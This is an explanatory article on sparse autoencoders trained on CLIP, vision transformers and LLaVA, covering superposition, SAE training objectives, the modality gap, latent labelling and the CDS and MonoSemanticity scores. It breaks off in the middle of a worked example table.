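# Sparse autoencoders on CLIP, vision transformers and vision-language models

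## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why train one on an image model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It takes an activation vector, which is the list of numbers that the larger network computes at some layer for some input. It then approximates this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept that a person could name, such as snow, a bicycle wheel or handwriting. The method became popular for studying language models. Since 2024, researchers have also trained SAEs on image encoders such as CLIP, and on assistants such as LLaVA, in which a language model receives an image as a sequence of vectors among the words of a conversation.

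What an SAE can find depends on which vectors it gets, and image models offer several kinds.

### CLIP, vision transformers and LLaVA

CLIP is a pair of networks from OpenAI, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million images with their accompanying text, which they collected from the internet with the help of 500,000 search queries. Each encoder ends in a linear projection, and both projections lead into the same space, the joint embedding space. A photograph becomes one vector there, and so does a sentence. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

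$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training is contrastive. A batch of $N$ image-caption pairs allows $N \times N$ pairings, of which only $N$ are right, and training raises the cosine similarity of the right ones while lowering that of the rest. With CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs, that makes over a billion pairings at a time. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ is then

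$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Half of the loss is the average of $-\log p_i$ over the batch. The other half is the same average with the roles swapped, picking an image for each caption. The temperature $\tau$ is learned and ended up at 1/100 in CLIP, so a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity makes one caption about 150 times as probable as another. The loss only requires the right caption to be more similar to the image than the wrong ones are, so an image and its caption can land on different points.

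The image encoders that matter here are mostly vision transformers. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes a sequence of vectors as input, so an image's grid of pixels must first be converted into such a sequence. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) does this by cutting an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a position embedding that marks where the patch was. The version of CLIP that LLaVA-style assistants often use, ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels, divides each image into 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. It uses the "Large" transformer, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 dimensions.

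Every layer computes an update to each of these vectors and adds it on. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The updates come partly from attention, which lets each position draw on all the others. By the later layers, a patch token (the vector for one square) may therefore carry information from beyond its own square. The token over a dog's ear, for example, may carry information about the whole dog or the room. The sequence also has one extra token, called CLS, with no patch of its own. Its state after the last layer serves as the summary of the whole image, and CLIP projects this summary into the joint space.

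LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), uses the same encoder differently. It takes the grid of patch tokens from CLIP and multiplies each one by a trained matrix, $\mathbf{H} = \mathbf{W}\cdot\mathbf{Z}$, where $\mathbf{Z}$ holds the patch tokens. The products have as many dimensions as the word embeddings of the language model Vicuna, so Vicuna can process them as though they were words. CLIP's weights stayed fixed throughout training, which had two stages. The first stage trained only $\mathbf{W}$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. The second trained $\mathbf{W}$ and Vicuna together, on 158,000 examples of instructions about images.

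A few months later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and switches to a 336-pixel encoder. The network projects all 576 patch tokens from 1,024 dimensions to 4,096 in the setup *OnceSelect* (2026) documents, which uses a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and to 5,120 in the setup *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The language model's input has a fixed order, which Zhuang, Lu and colleagues (2024) give in *ST³* as the system prompt, the image tokens, the user's instruction, and the answer generated so far.

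LLaVA-1.5 takes its patch tokens from CLIP's penultimate layer, before the projection into the joint space where CLIP compares images with captions. It does not use CLIP's text encoder.

### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is one coordinate of a model's activation vector. The obvious way to study a network is to look at the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly. This sometimes works well, but it often turns up neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers checked whether it was detecting some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, and concluded that it responds separately to whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds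 to one concept is monosemantic.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. An $n$-dimensional space fits only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, since one active concept looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present in any one input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the trade-off in a tiny network that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored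 four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

That large networks do the same is still a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results generalise. The numbers for CLIP are at least suggestive, since its encoder has 1,024 dimensions and its training data was collected using half a million search queries.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, however, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the two as related but distinct. Suppose a two-dimensional space holds just two concepts, one along each diagonal. The space has room for both, yet each neuron responds to both concepts because they don't line up with the axes. In transformers, Elhage and colleagues point out that some layers have a privileged basis, because an activation function acts on each coordinate separately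 and so gives concepts a reason to line up with the coordinates. The residual stream has no such function. One could rotate it, undo the rotation in the next weights, and have the same model with entirely different "neurons". They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable in such a space. Many SAEs for CLIP work on the residual stream, so when their latents are compared with neurons there, there was little reason to expect the neurons to be interpretable in the first place.

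### How the autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, then the task is to recover the directions from examples of their sums. An SAE attempts this with two matrices. In the notation of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which trains SAEs on CLIP, an activation vector $\mathbf{v}$ with $d$ dimensions goes through an encoder and then a decoder:

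$$\phi(\mathbf{v}) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\phi(\mathbf{v})+\mathbf{b}$$

The encoder subtracts a learned bias $\mathbf{b}$, multiplies by $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ and applies an activation function $\sigma$. This gives $\phi(\mathbf{v})$, a list of $\omega$ activations, one for each latent. Some papers, including this one, also call latents "neurons". The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's decoder direction, one row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, then sums the results and adds the bias. The ratio $\omega/d$ is the expansion factor. In this paper it ranges from 1 to 64, or from 1,024 to 65,536 latents for a 1,024-dimensional vector.

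In the simplest version $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{v}) = \|\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\phi(\mathbf{v})\|_1$$

The reconstruction term on the left penalises the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term penalises the sum of the latent activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The L0 is the number of latents active on one input.

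A case with two dimensions and three latents shows what the sparsity term does. Let the decoder directions be $(1, 0)$ for grass, $(0, 1)$ for water and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for dogs, all of length 1, and let the bias be $(0.5, 0.3)$. A photograph of a dog produces the activation vector $(1.7, 1.9)$. Subtracting the bias leaves $(1.2, 1.6)$. Both neurons are well above zero, though the picture contains neither grass nor water. The dictionary can rebuild this vector perfectly in two ways:

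- 1.2 of grass plus 1.6 of water, with activations that sum to 2.8;
- 2.0 of dog, since $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$, with activations that sum to 2.0.

Both reconstruction errors are zero, so only the sparsity term differs. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is 0.28 for grass and water and 0.20 for the dog, so training favours the dog.

The sparsity penalty also shrinks every activation below its correct value. In the same example, lowering the dog latent from 2.0 to 1.95 raises the reconstruction error by only 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the total loss falls.

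TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. The activation function keeps the $K$ largest latent activations and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the L0 directly. If the encoder weights in the example equal the decoder directions, the three latents receive 1.2, 1.6 and $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.0$. With a ReLU, all three stay active and the reconstruction overshoots to $(2.4, 3.2)$ before the bias is added. With $K = 1$, only the dog latent stays active, and the SAE returns exactly $(1.7, 1.9)$. Real reconstructions are never this exact. If the input moves slightly, to $(1.6, 2.0)$, the same latent receives 2.02 and the SAE returns about $(1.71, 1.92)$, a squared error of roughly 0.02.

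A fixed $K$ gives every input the same number of latents, though a crowded street presumably needs more than a blank wall. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, an average of $K$ per input, so the street can use more latents than the wall.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the reconstruction term instead. The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE reconstructs the vector several times, first from a small group at the start of the order, then from larger groups that contain it, and finally from all the latents. With 1,024 latents and the proportions in the CLIP paper above, these groups are the first 64, 192, 448 and 1,024 latents. The reconstruction term is the sum of the errors from each reconstruction. Because the earliest latents have to reconstruct the vector tolerably well without the rest, training pushes them towards broad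 concepts and leaves fine distinctions to later latents. Since only the reconstruction term changes, the Matryoshka method can be used with ReLU or BatchTopK.

These losses reward an SAE for reconstructing vectors from few parts, which doesn't guarantee that the parts mean anything to a person. Someone has to look at the images that activate a latent and decide what, if anything, they have in common. The example above started with the label "dog", but in practice the label is chosen after this inspection and can be wrong.

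One reason to train a sparse autoencoder on an image encoder is that vision models provided the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. CLIP is also the only source of visual information for a LLaVA-type assistant, so the language model has no visual evidence for anything missing from CLIP's patch tokens. And because CLIP learned from captions, researchers can use its latents to study whether a concept has the same direction in pictures as in words, a question that doesn't apply to a text-only model.

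### The modality gap

The geometry of the joint space makes that last question harder to answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions, rather than mixing by subject. They define the modality gap as the difference between the centres of the two clouds, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\bar{\mathbf{y}}$, where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean of the image embeddings and $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ the mean of the text embeddings. On 5,000 image-caption pairs from the MSCOCO dataset, the length of this difference was 0.82. Because all the embeddings have length 1, a gap this large means that the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption cannot average more than about 0.66 on those pairs, however well the captions fit.

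The gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues found it in networks with random weights. An untrained encoder sends all its inputs into one narrow cone of the space, and two encoders with different random weights have different cones. The contrastive loss then leaves the cones apart. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy, 2024) explains why. In a randomly initialised CLIP with 512 dimensions, nearly all the variation among image embeddings lay in 25 dimensions and nearly all the variation among text embeddings in 230. In each of the remaining dimensions, all images had about the same value and all captions had about the same, different value. The gradient on an image embedding is built from differences between caption embeddings, which are close to zero in these dimensions, so training does almost nothing to bring the two values together. On this account, an image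 and its caption differ by a nearly constant vector plus some noise, and the constant part is at right angles to the directions that carry content.

The gap between modalities is a problem for an SAE because it has a single bias $\mathbf{b}$. If the training data mix images and captions equally and the bias settles at the overall mean, every image is about 0.41 to one side of it and every caption about 0.41 to the other. The dictionary has to account for that offset, and researchers have found latents in joint spaces that are active almost only on images or almost only on text (unimodal latents). Zhang and colleagues close the gap by subtracting each modality's mean beforehand, which removes the constant part of the offset but leaves the noise.

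### Three meanings of "multimodal"

Papers on this subject call a neuron or latent multimodal in three different situations, which the concept of a dog can illustrate.

A unit inside CLIP's image encoder may respond both to a photograph of a dog and to a photograph of a sign with the word "dog" on it. OpenAI researchers reported "multimodal neurons" of this kind in CLIP in 2021. Both inputs are images, so CLIP's text encoder is not involved. The result only requires the image encoder to recognize written words, which is unsurprising because Radford and colleagues list optical character recognition among the skills CLIP learns in training.

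A latent in a dictionary for the joint embedding space may be active on both photographs of dogs and the text caption "a dog asleep on a sofa". Separate encoders produce the image and text vectors, which have to activate the same latent even though they lie in different regions of the space, a separation called the modality gap.

Finally, a latent inside LLaVA's language model may be active on both the image tokens that cover the dog and the word "dog" in the user's question. The image tokens and the word pass through the same network in one sequence. The LLaVA team brought them into the same space by training a projection and later adjusting the language model.

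Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. An image encoder can represent a dog and the written word "dog" similarly while captions about dogs activate a quite different latent in the joint space, because being able to read text in images does not close the modality gap. A joint-space latent that works equally well for photographs and captions is weak evidence about LLaVA, which takes its patch tokens from an earlier layer and discards the text encoder. Conversely, if image tokens and words share latents in the language model, the projection or the second stage of training may have produced the match, and CLIP's own embeddings of pictures and captions could still be far apart.

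## How are dictionaries trained on image encoders, and what do they contain?

CLIP's ViT-L/14 divides an image at a resolution of 224 pixels into 256 patches. Each of its 24 layers outputs 257 vectors, one for each patch and one for the CLS token. The model then produces a final vector, which is the image's position in the joint embedding space. Researchers can train an SAE on any of these vectors, and the choice limits what the latents can represent. The first dictionaries, in 2024, used a single vector per image.

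### The first dictionaries

In 2024, Hugo Fry trained an SAE on the CLS token of CLIP's "Large" vision transformer, and believed it to be the first published work of its kind on a vision model. He chose the CLS token because he wanted concepts that apply to the whole image, and a late layer because he expected more abstract concepts there. The dictionary had 65,536 latents. He trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and an average of 26 latents were active on each image. The SAE explained 86% of the variance, which is

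$$1-\frac{\sum\|\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}\|^2}{\sum\|\mathbf{v}-\bar{\mathbf{v}}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ is the mean activation vector.

Fry found latents for the First World War era, the 1950s, Italy, rain, taxidermy, mothers with babies, and animals eating other animals. The images that most activated the Italy latent included some Italian writing and a photograph of a dog, with a watermark ending in ".it". He also looked at neurons in the MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each vector separately) just before this point. He judged all of them polysemantic, typically responding to three or four unrelated concepts each, but this was one person's impression, and he knew which images came from latents and which from neurons.

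Unlike the Italy latent, the vast majority of latents were active very rarely, on images with no common subject, and their encoder weights pointed in almost the same direction. Fry retrained with 16,384 latents, a quarter as many, and got similar results. One image activated 6,458 of them. The original dictionary's size, 65,536 latents, is therefore a very poor estimate of how many concepts he found.

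Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 163,840 latents on the final image embeddings of a larger, open-source CLIP model, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. Only about 58,000 latents were ever active, and the rest are called dead latents. The active ones included latents for golden retrievers, nudity, image borders and "there being two of something". Many of the most active were for borders, compression artefacts or slight differences in light, while those for objects and scenes were less active.

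Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) independently developed *Discover-then-Name* at about the same time, using a dictionary for image classification. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on CLIP's image features, named each latent automatically, and then trained linear classifiers on the latent activations alone. The result is a concept bottleneck, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of named concepts. A person can see how much each concept contributed to a prediction of "ambulance", though a poorly named latent makes the explanation misleading. Earlier bottlenecks generally needed a list of concepts for each task, but *Discover-then-Name* uses the same latents for every dataset.

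In late 2024, Hyesu Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on patch tokens from a frozen CLIP, using ImageNet images. It gives every latent a separate activation on each image patch, and these activations can be combined for an image, a class or a whole dataset. According to *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026), PatchSAE sorts latents by their activations on classes and on the dataset, then removes some to measure their influence on classification. Lim and colleagues used it to compare CLIP with a version adapted to particular tasks using a method called MaPLe.

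Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a plain ReLU SAE, also on patch tokens, which they sampled at random from the residual stream. Their contribution is mostly methodological. They start from something a vision model does, use the latents to propose an explanation, and treat that explanation as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

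In the same month, *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) applied Matryoshka training to CLIP. This training encourages one dictionary to keep both a latent for dogs and separate latents for each breed.

### What each choice changes

The choice of layer matters most for the CLS token, which starts as the same vector for every image and gains information about the image through attention. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the CLS token at all 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without captions. The latents were barely active in the early layers, and they concluded that the token held no information there. At layer 24, most latents were active either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. By layer 36, many more were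 active on sensible groups of classes, such as whales.

There is less evidence on CLIP. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* released eight SAEs for different layers of a ViT-L model. Layer 20 scored best on an automated interpretability test, whereas most previous work used layer 22. The team warned that it had not demonstrated anything rigorously.

A dictionary for the CLS token gives one list of active latents per image, but not where they occur in it. Patch tokens have locations, and there are far more of them. The 4.5 million images used to train each SAE in *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* yielded about 1.2 billion training vectors. Patches near the edge of the image were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle, presumably because photographers put their subject there. Some researchers train on only a sample of the patch tokens. Ro and colleagues, for example, take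 four at random from each image.

The training images determine which differences the SAE can learn. Daujotas repeated his work with 5 million images from LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images from the web, and the explained variance fell from 88% to 65%. He thought the new images were more varied and so harder to compress, but he also halved the number of latents to 81,920, so the drop may not be due to the images alone. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog, and Fry found a surprising number of ambulances among the top images for his Italy latent, which he attributed to the dataset. If a collection has few pictures of Italy, the top images for such a latent will include other things.

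When Fry inserted the SAE into CLIP, so that later layers received the reconstruction instead of the original vector, CLIP's contrastive loss on ImageNet fell from 1.895 to 1.775, even though the reconstruction was imperfect. He could not explain this at first. The explanation he later accepted is that the SAE, trained only on ImageNet, keeps the directions along which ImageNet pictures differ and discards others that CLIP learned from its much broader training data. On ImageNet, those other directions may be little more than noise. If so, the same SAE should worsen CLIP's performance on other kinds of pictures.

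More latents leave room for finer concepts, but many may be wasted. About 64% of the latents in Daujotas's first dictionary were dead. A wide dictionary can avoid this, since the released *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* has an expansion factor of 64 and no dead latents after training on about 123 million images. Ro and colleagues address dead latents with an extra loss term that briefly reactivates them and trains them to reconstruct whatever the live ones got wrong. A low count of dead latents is only weak evidence that a dictionary is useful, because Fry's had none and most of its latents were still useless.

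Sparser SAEs describe an image with fewer latents but in less detail. Daujotas found that they had latents for broad subjects, while less sparse SAEs split a subject such as cats into several latents with different nuances. Less sparse SAEs reconstruct images better, but their longer lists of active latents are harder for a person to use. Because an SAE with enough active latents can copy its input, explained variance means little without the L0. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* found that sparsity and width were the settings that most affected monosemanticity.

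| Dictionary | Vectors from CLIP | Training images | Latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fry | CLS token, late layer | ImageNet | 65,536 | 26 |
| Daujotas, second run | Image embedding | 5 million from LAION-2B | 81,920 | about 60 |
| *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* | All 257 tokens, eight layers | 4.5 million from LAION-2B | 65,536 | 32 |
| *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* | CLS token, layer 9 | about 123 million | 49,152 | 64 |
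| Ro and colleagues | Sampled patch tokens, final layer | ImageNet | 24,576 or 32,768 | about 30 |

### How latents get their names

Researchers usually name a latent by describing what the 16 or so images that activate it most have in common. Those images may share more than one thing, and the description covers only the strongest activations. To check his labels, Fry generated images by optimising them to activate a given latent. For the latent he had labelled "tennis", the result contained rackets, balls, wristbands and the letters "ATP" (Association of Tennis Professionals), which makes it less likely that the top photographs were about tennis by coincidence. Another check is to suppress the latent and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the name, as *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) does with blond hair.

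58,000 latents are too many to label by hand, so Daujotas gave Google's Gemini the top images for each latent, along with a generated picture of the latent's effect, and asked for a label. A human reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great explanations.

If the dictionary lies in the joint embedding space, there is a shortcut. Each decoder direction is a vector in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so Rao and colleagues take a large list of words and name each latent after the one with the highest cosine similarity to its decoder direction. One might expect the modality gap to ruin this, but it mostly cancels out. Write each text embedding as $\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{m}$ is the mean of all the texts and $\mathbf{r}_i$ is what distinguishes text $i$. For a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1, the similarity is

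$$\mathbf{d}\cdot(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{r}_i)=\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r}_i$$

The first term is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect which word is chosen. A harder problem is that some word is always chosen, so a latent for compression artefacts gets a name even if the list contains nothing suitable.

Fry tried something similar, mapping his latents' encoder directions straight into the joint space and comparing them with captions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. He reported that it "did not work at all", and decoder directions did not give good explanations either. He had worked on this for less than a day. It may have failed partly because his dictionary was trained on the residual stream, so the mapping skipped any processing CLIP still had to do, and partly because the ImageNet classes include nothing like "Italy" or "the 1950s".

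### SpLiCE and its fixed vocabulary

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) avoid the naming problem by choosing the words first. Their dictionary consists of the text embeddings of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, after removing sexual content and near-duplicates. SpLiCE learns no directions and only selects and weights the words for each image.

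Here the modality gap does matter, because sums of text embeddings have to reproduce an image embedding. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract each modality's mean first, as Zhang and colleagues do, and rescale everything to length 1. Write $\mathbf{z}$ for the resulting image vector, $\mathbf{C}$ for the matrix of word vectors and $\mathbf{w}$ for the weights. The task is

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}\ge 0}\|\mathbf{w}\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad\cos(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{C}\mathbf{w})\ge 1-\epsilon$$

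The goal is to find the shortest list of words whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as the image's embedding. In practice, the method solves a relaxed version of this problem, because directly minimising the number of nonzero weights is very hard. The recommended length is 10 to 30 words per image. Weights cannot be negative, since a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning.

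All this assumes that CLIP adds concepts together. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. The best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a simple average, but the weighted sum was only a fair but rough approximation of the real embedding. The cosine similarity between them was 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the squared length unaccounted for.

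SpLiCE nearly matches CLIP's accuracy at zero-shot classification, in which the model picks the class name closest to the image, even though its reconstructions have low cosine similarity to the original embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues infer that SpLiCE loses only non-semantic content. The accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because zero-shot classification compares images with words, so losing visual content that has no word would hardly affect the score.

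Trained dictionaries do contain concepts that are not on any list of common nouns, such as "there being two of something" and Fry's latents for repeated identical animals and for animals eating other animals. SpLiCE could describe a photograph of a lion with a zebra carcass as "lion" plus "zebra" plus "eating", but it has no single entry for the situation. Its advantages are that every entry has a reliable name and nothing needs to be trained. Bhalla and colleagues used SpLiCE to find that images of women in the CIFAR100 dataset often feature swimwear, a correlation that a classifier could learn by accident.

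### Categories and classification

Top-activating images and text labels both rely on someone, or some model, to judge whether a concept makes sense. Olson and colleagues found a way to compare latents with categories that already exist. The ImageNet classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that Pembroke Corgi falls under corgi and corgi under dog. For a latent $k$, let $C_k$ be the set of classes that activate it, and let $h_k$ be the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all. If $L(h_k)$ is the set of ImageNet classes in that category, the latent's ontological coverage is

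$$\frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}$$

Suppose a category contains ten classes and a latent is active on eight of them, with no narrower category that holds all eight. Its coverage is 0.8. If the latent is also active on teapots, the narrowest category that holds all its classes may be as broad as "object", with hundreds of classes, and this single exception lowers coverage almost to zero. However, any latent active on only one class gets a perfect score.

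Across all layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE latents had coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the model's own neurons. This is clear evidence that SAEs find some real categories, although only about one latent in a thousand reached that level. At layer 36, 90 latents each perfectly covered a category of several classes, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments or warships.

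Olson and colleagues also used latents for classification. They trained three types of SAE on ImageNet for DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet (an older kind of image network), with several widths and a large range of sparsity settings. The type of SAE made little difference to accuracy. Sparsity hardly mattered for DINOv2, but CLIP's accuracy fell when very few latents were active. They then compared linear classifiers trained on the latents with ones trained on the original embeddings, testing them on ImageNet and four datasets with the same kinds of object: new photographs (V2), sketches (S), difficult natural photographs (A), and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons (R). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

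| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | V2 | S | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 embedding | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 latents | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP embedding | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP latents | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet embedding | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet latents | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

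The results of Olson and colleagues only partly support their claim that SAEs generalise to new kinds of image better than the original embeddings do. For DINOv2 and CLIP, the SAE latents do better in five of the eight comparisons outside ImageNet, but their average over the four datasets is slightly lower, at 66.7 against 67.6 for DINOv2 and 55.4 against 55.8 for CLIP. For ResNet, the latents do worse in every comparison.

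This pattern roughly fits Fry's explanation. An SAE trained on ImageNet helps on ImageNet and on photographs taken to resemble it, but lowers DINOv2's score on art by almost nine points. Olson and colleagues suspect that training on ImageNet made its classes easier to fit. The larger number of inputs to the classifier probably doesn't explain the gain, because SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original embeddings.

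### What a patch-level heatmap shows

Researchers often display a latent from a patch-token dictionary as a heatmap, which colours each patch of the image by how active the latent is there. Patch tokens in late layers also carry information from other patches, so the bright patches may not be the part of the image the latent is about. For example, large vision transformers have outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually long vectors that tend to appear in plain background areas. Earlier work found that these tokens carry little detail about their own patch and a lot about the whole image.

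Ro and colleagues devised the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) to identify latents that behave this way. They enlarge an image to be one patch wider and taller than the model needs, then take two crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right, which are offset by one patch in each direction. Nearly all patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but in different positions and with slightly different surroundings at the edge of the image. A latent that depends on a patch's contents should activate on that patch in both crops.

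For each latent, they take the five images that activate it most and compute its heatmap on the shared patches of both crops. They scale each heatmap to sum to 1 and measure the earth mover's distance between the two: treating one heatmap as piles of earth, this is the average distance the earth has to travel to form the other. With $D$ for the diagonal of the shared grid, the score is

$$\text{CDS}=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)},M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

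In the 336-pixel CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses, the shared grid is 23 patches square and its diagonal is about 32.5 patches. Ro and colleagues show one latent with a CDS of 0.017, so its activation moved by about half a patch on average. Another has a CDS of 0.32, so its activation moved by more than ten patches on average, almost half the width of the image, in response to a shift that barely changed it.

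Most latents have a low CDS, but the distribution also has separate peaks at higher values. Ro and colleagues set a different threshold for each model, and count 15% of latents as high-CDS in ViT-L/14, 29% in ViT-B/16 and 32% in the 336-pixel model. The high-CDS latents are mainly active on outlier tokens. In ViT-B/16, their average activation was 83 on outlier tokens and under 2 on all other tokens.

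For these latents, the bright squares on a heatmap mark where the model stored a summary of the scene, often in a patch of sky or wall, rather than where the evidence is. A slightly different crop would have moved the summary. The top-activating images also tended to have less in common, so the latents are harder to label.

Ro and colleagues then removed each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained linear classifiers on what was left. On the ADE20K dataset, where the task is to label every pixel of a scene, removing the low-CDS latents lowered the score for ViT-L/14 from 26.7 to 13.9, while removing the high-CDS latents lowered it only to 26.4. This fits the idea that low-CDS latents carry local detail. Three other families of vision transformer, including DINOv2, gave the same result.

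The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. Removing the high-CDS latents raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points in all three CLIP models, but removing the low-CDS latents also raised it by 2.2 points in the 336-pixel model. It would be surprising if both halves of the dictionary reduced accuracy. Each figure is the best of five training runs on the validation set, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

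A low CDS is also weaker evidence than the name "local" suggests, because the score measures whether an activation stays in place, not how much of the image contributed to it. For example, a latent might detect a whole dog but always activate on the patch containing the dog's nose. Its heatmap would be stable across crops, and viewers would conclude that the latent detects noses.

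## Are latents more monosemantic than neurons?

Hugo Fry judged CLIP's neurons to be polysemantic from his own impression of their top images. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Mateusz Pach and colleagues introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS), which anyone can compute for any unit, whether a neuron or a latent. It is the average similarity of the images that activate the unit, with more weight on those that activate it strongly. If a unit responds to a single concept, its images should resemble each other and the score should be high.

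### How the score works

The calculation needs a large, varied set of images that were not used to train the SAE. Pach and colleagues used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A separate image encoder, the judging encoder, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$. Most of their results use DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without captions, as the judging encoder.

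Next come the activations. Write $a_n$ for the unit's activation on image $n$. Units differ in how large their activations get, so the method rescales them to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde a_n=\frac{a_n-\min a}{\max a-\min a}$$

Each pair of images gets the weight $\tilde a_n\tilde a_m$, which is large only if both images activate the unit strongly. The score is the weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of different images:

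$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

Suppose a latent is active on only three images in the whole set: one koala at 5.0, another koala at 4.0, and a bus at 1.0. Every other image is at zero, so rescaling gives 1, 0.8 and 0.2. Say the judging encoder gives the following similarities:

| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
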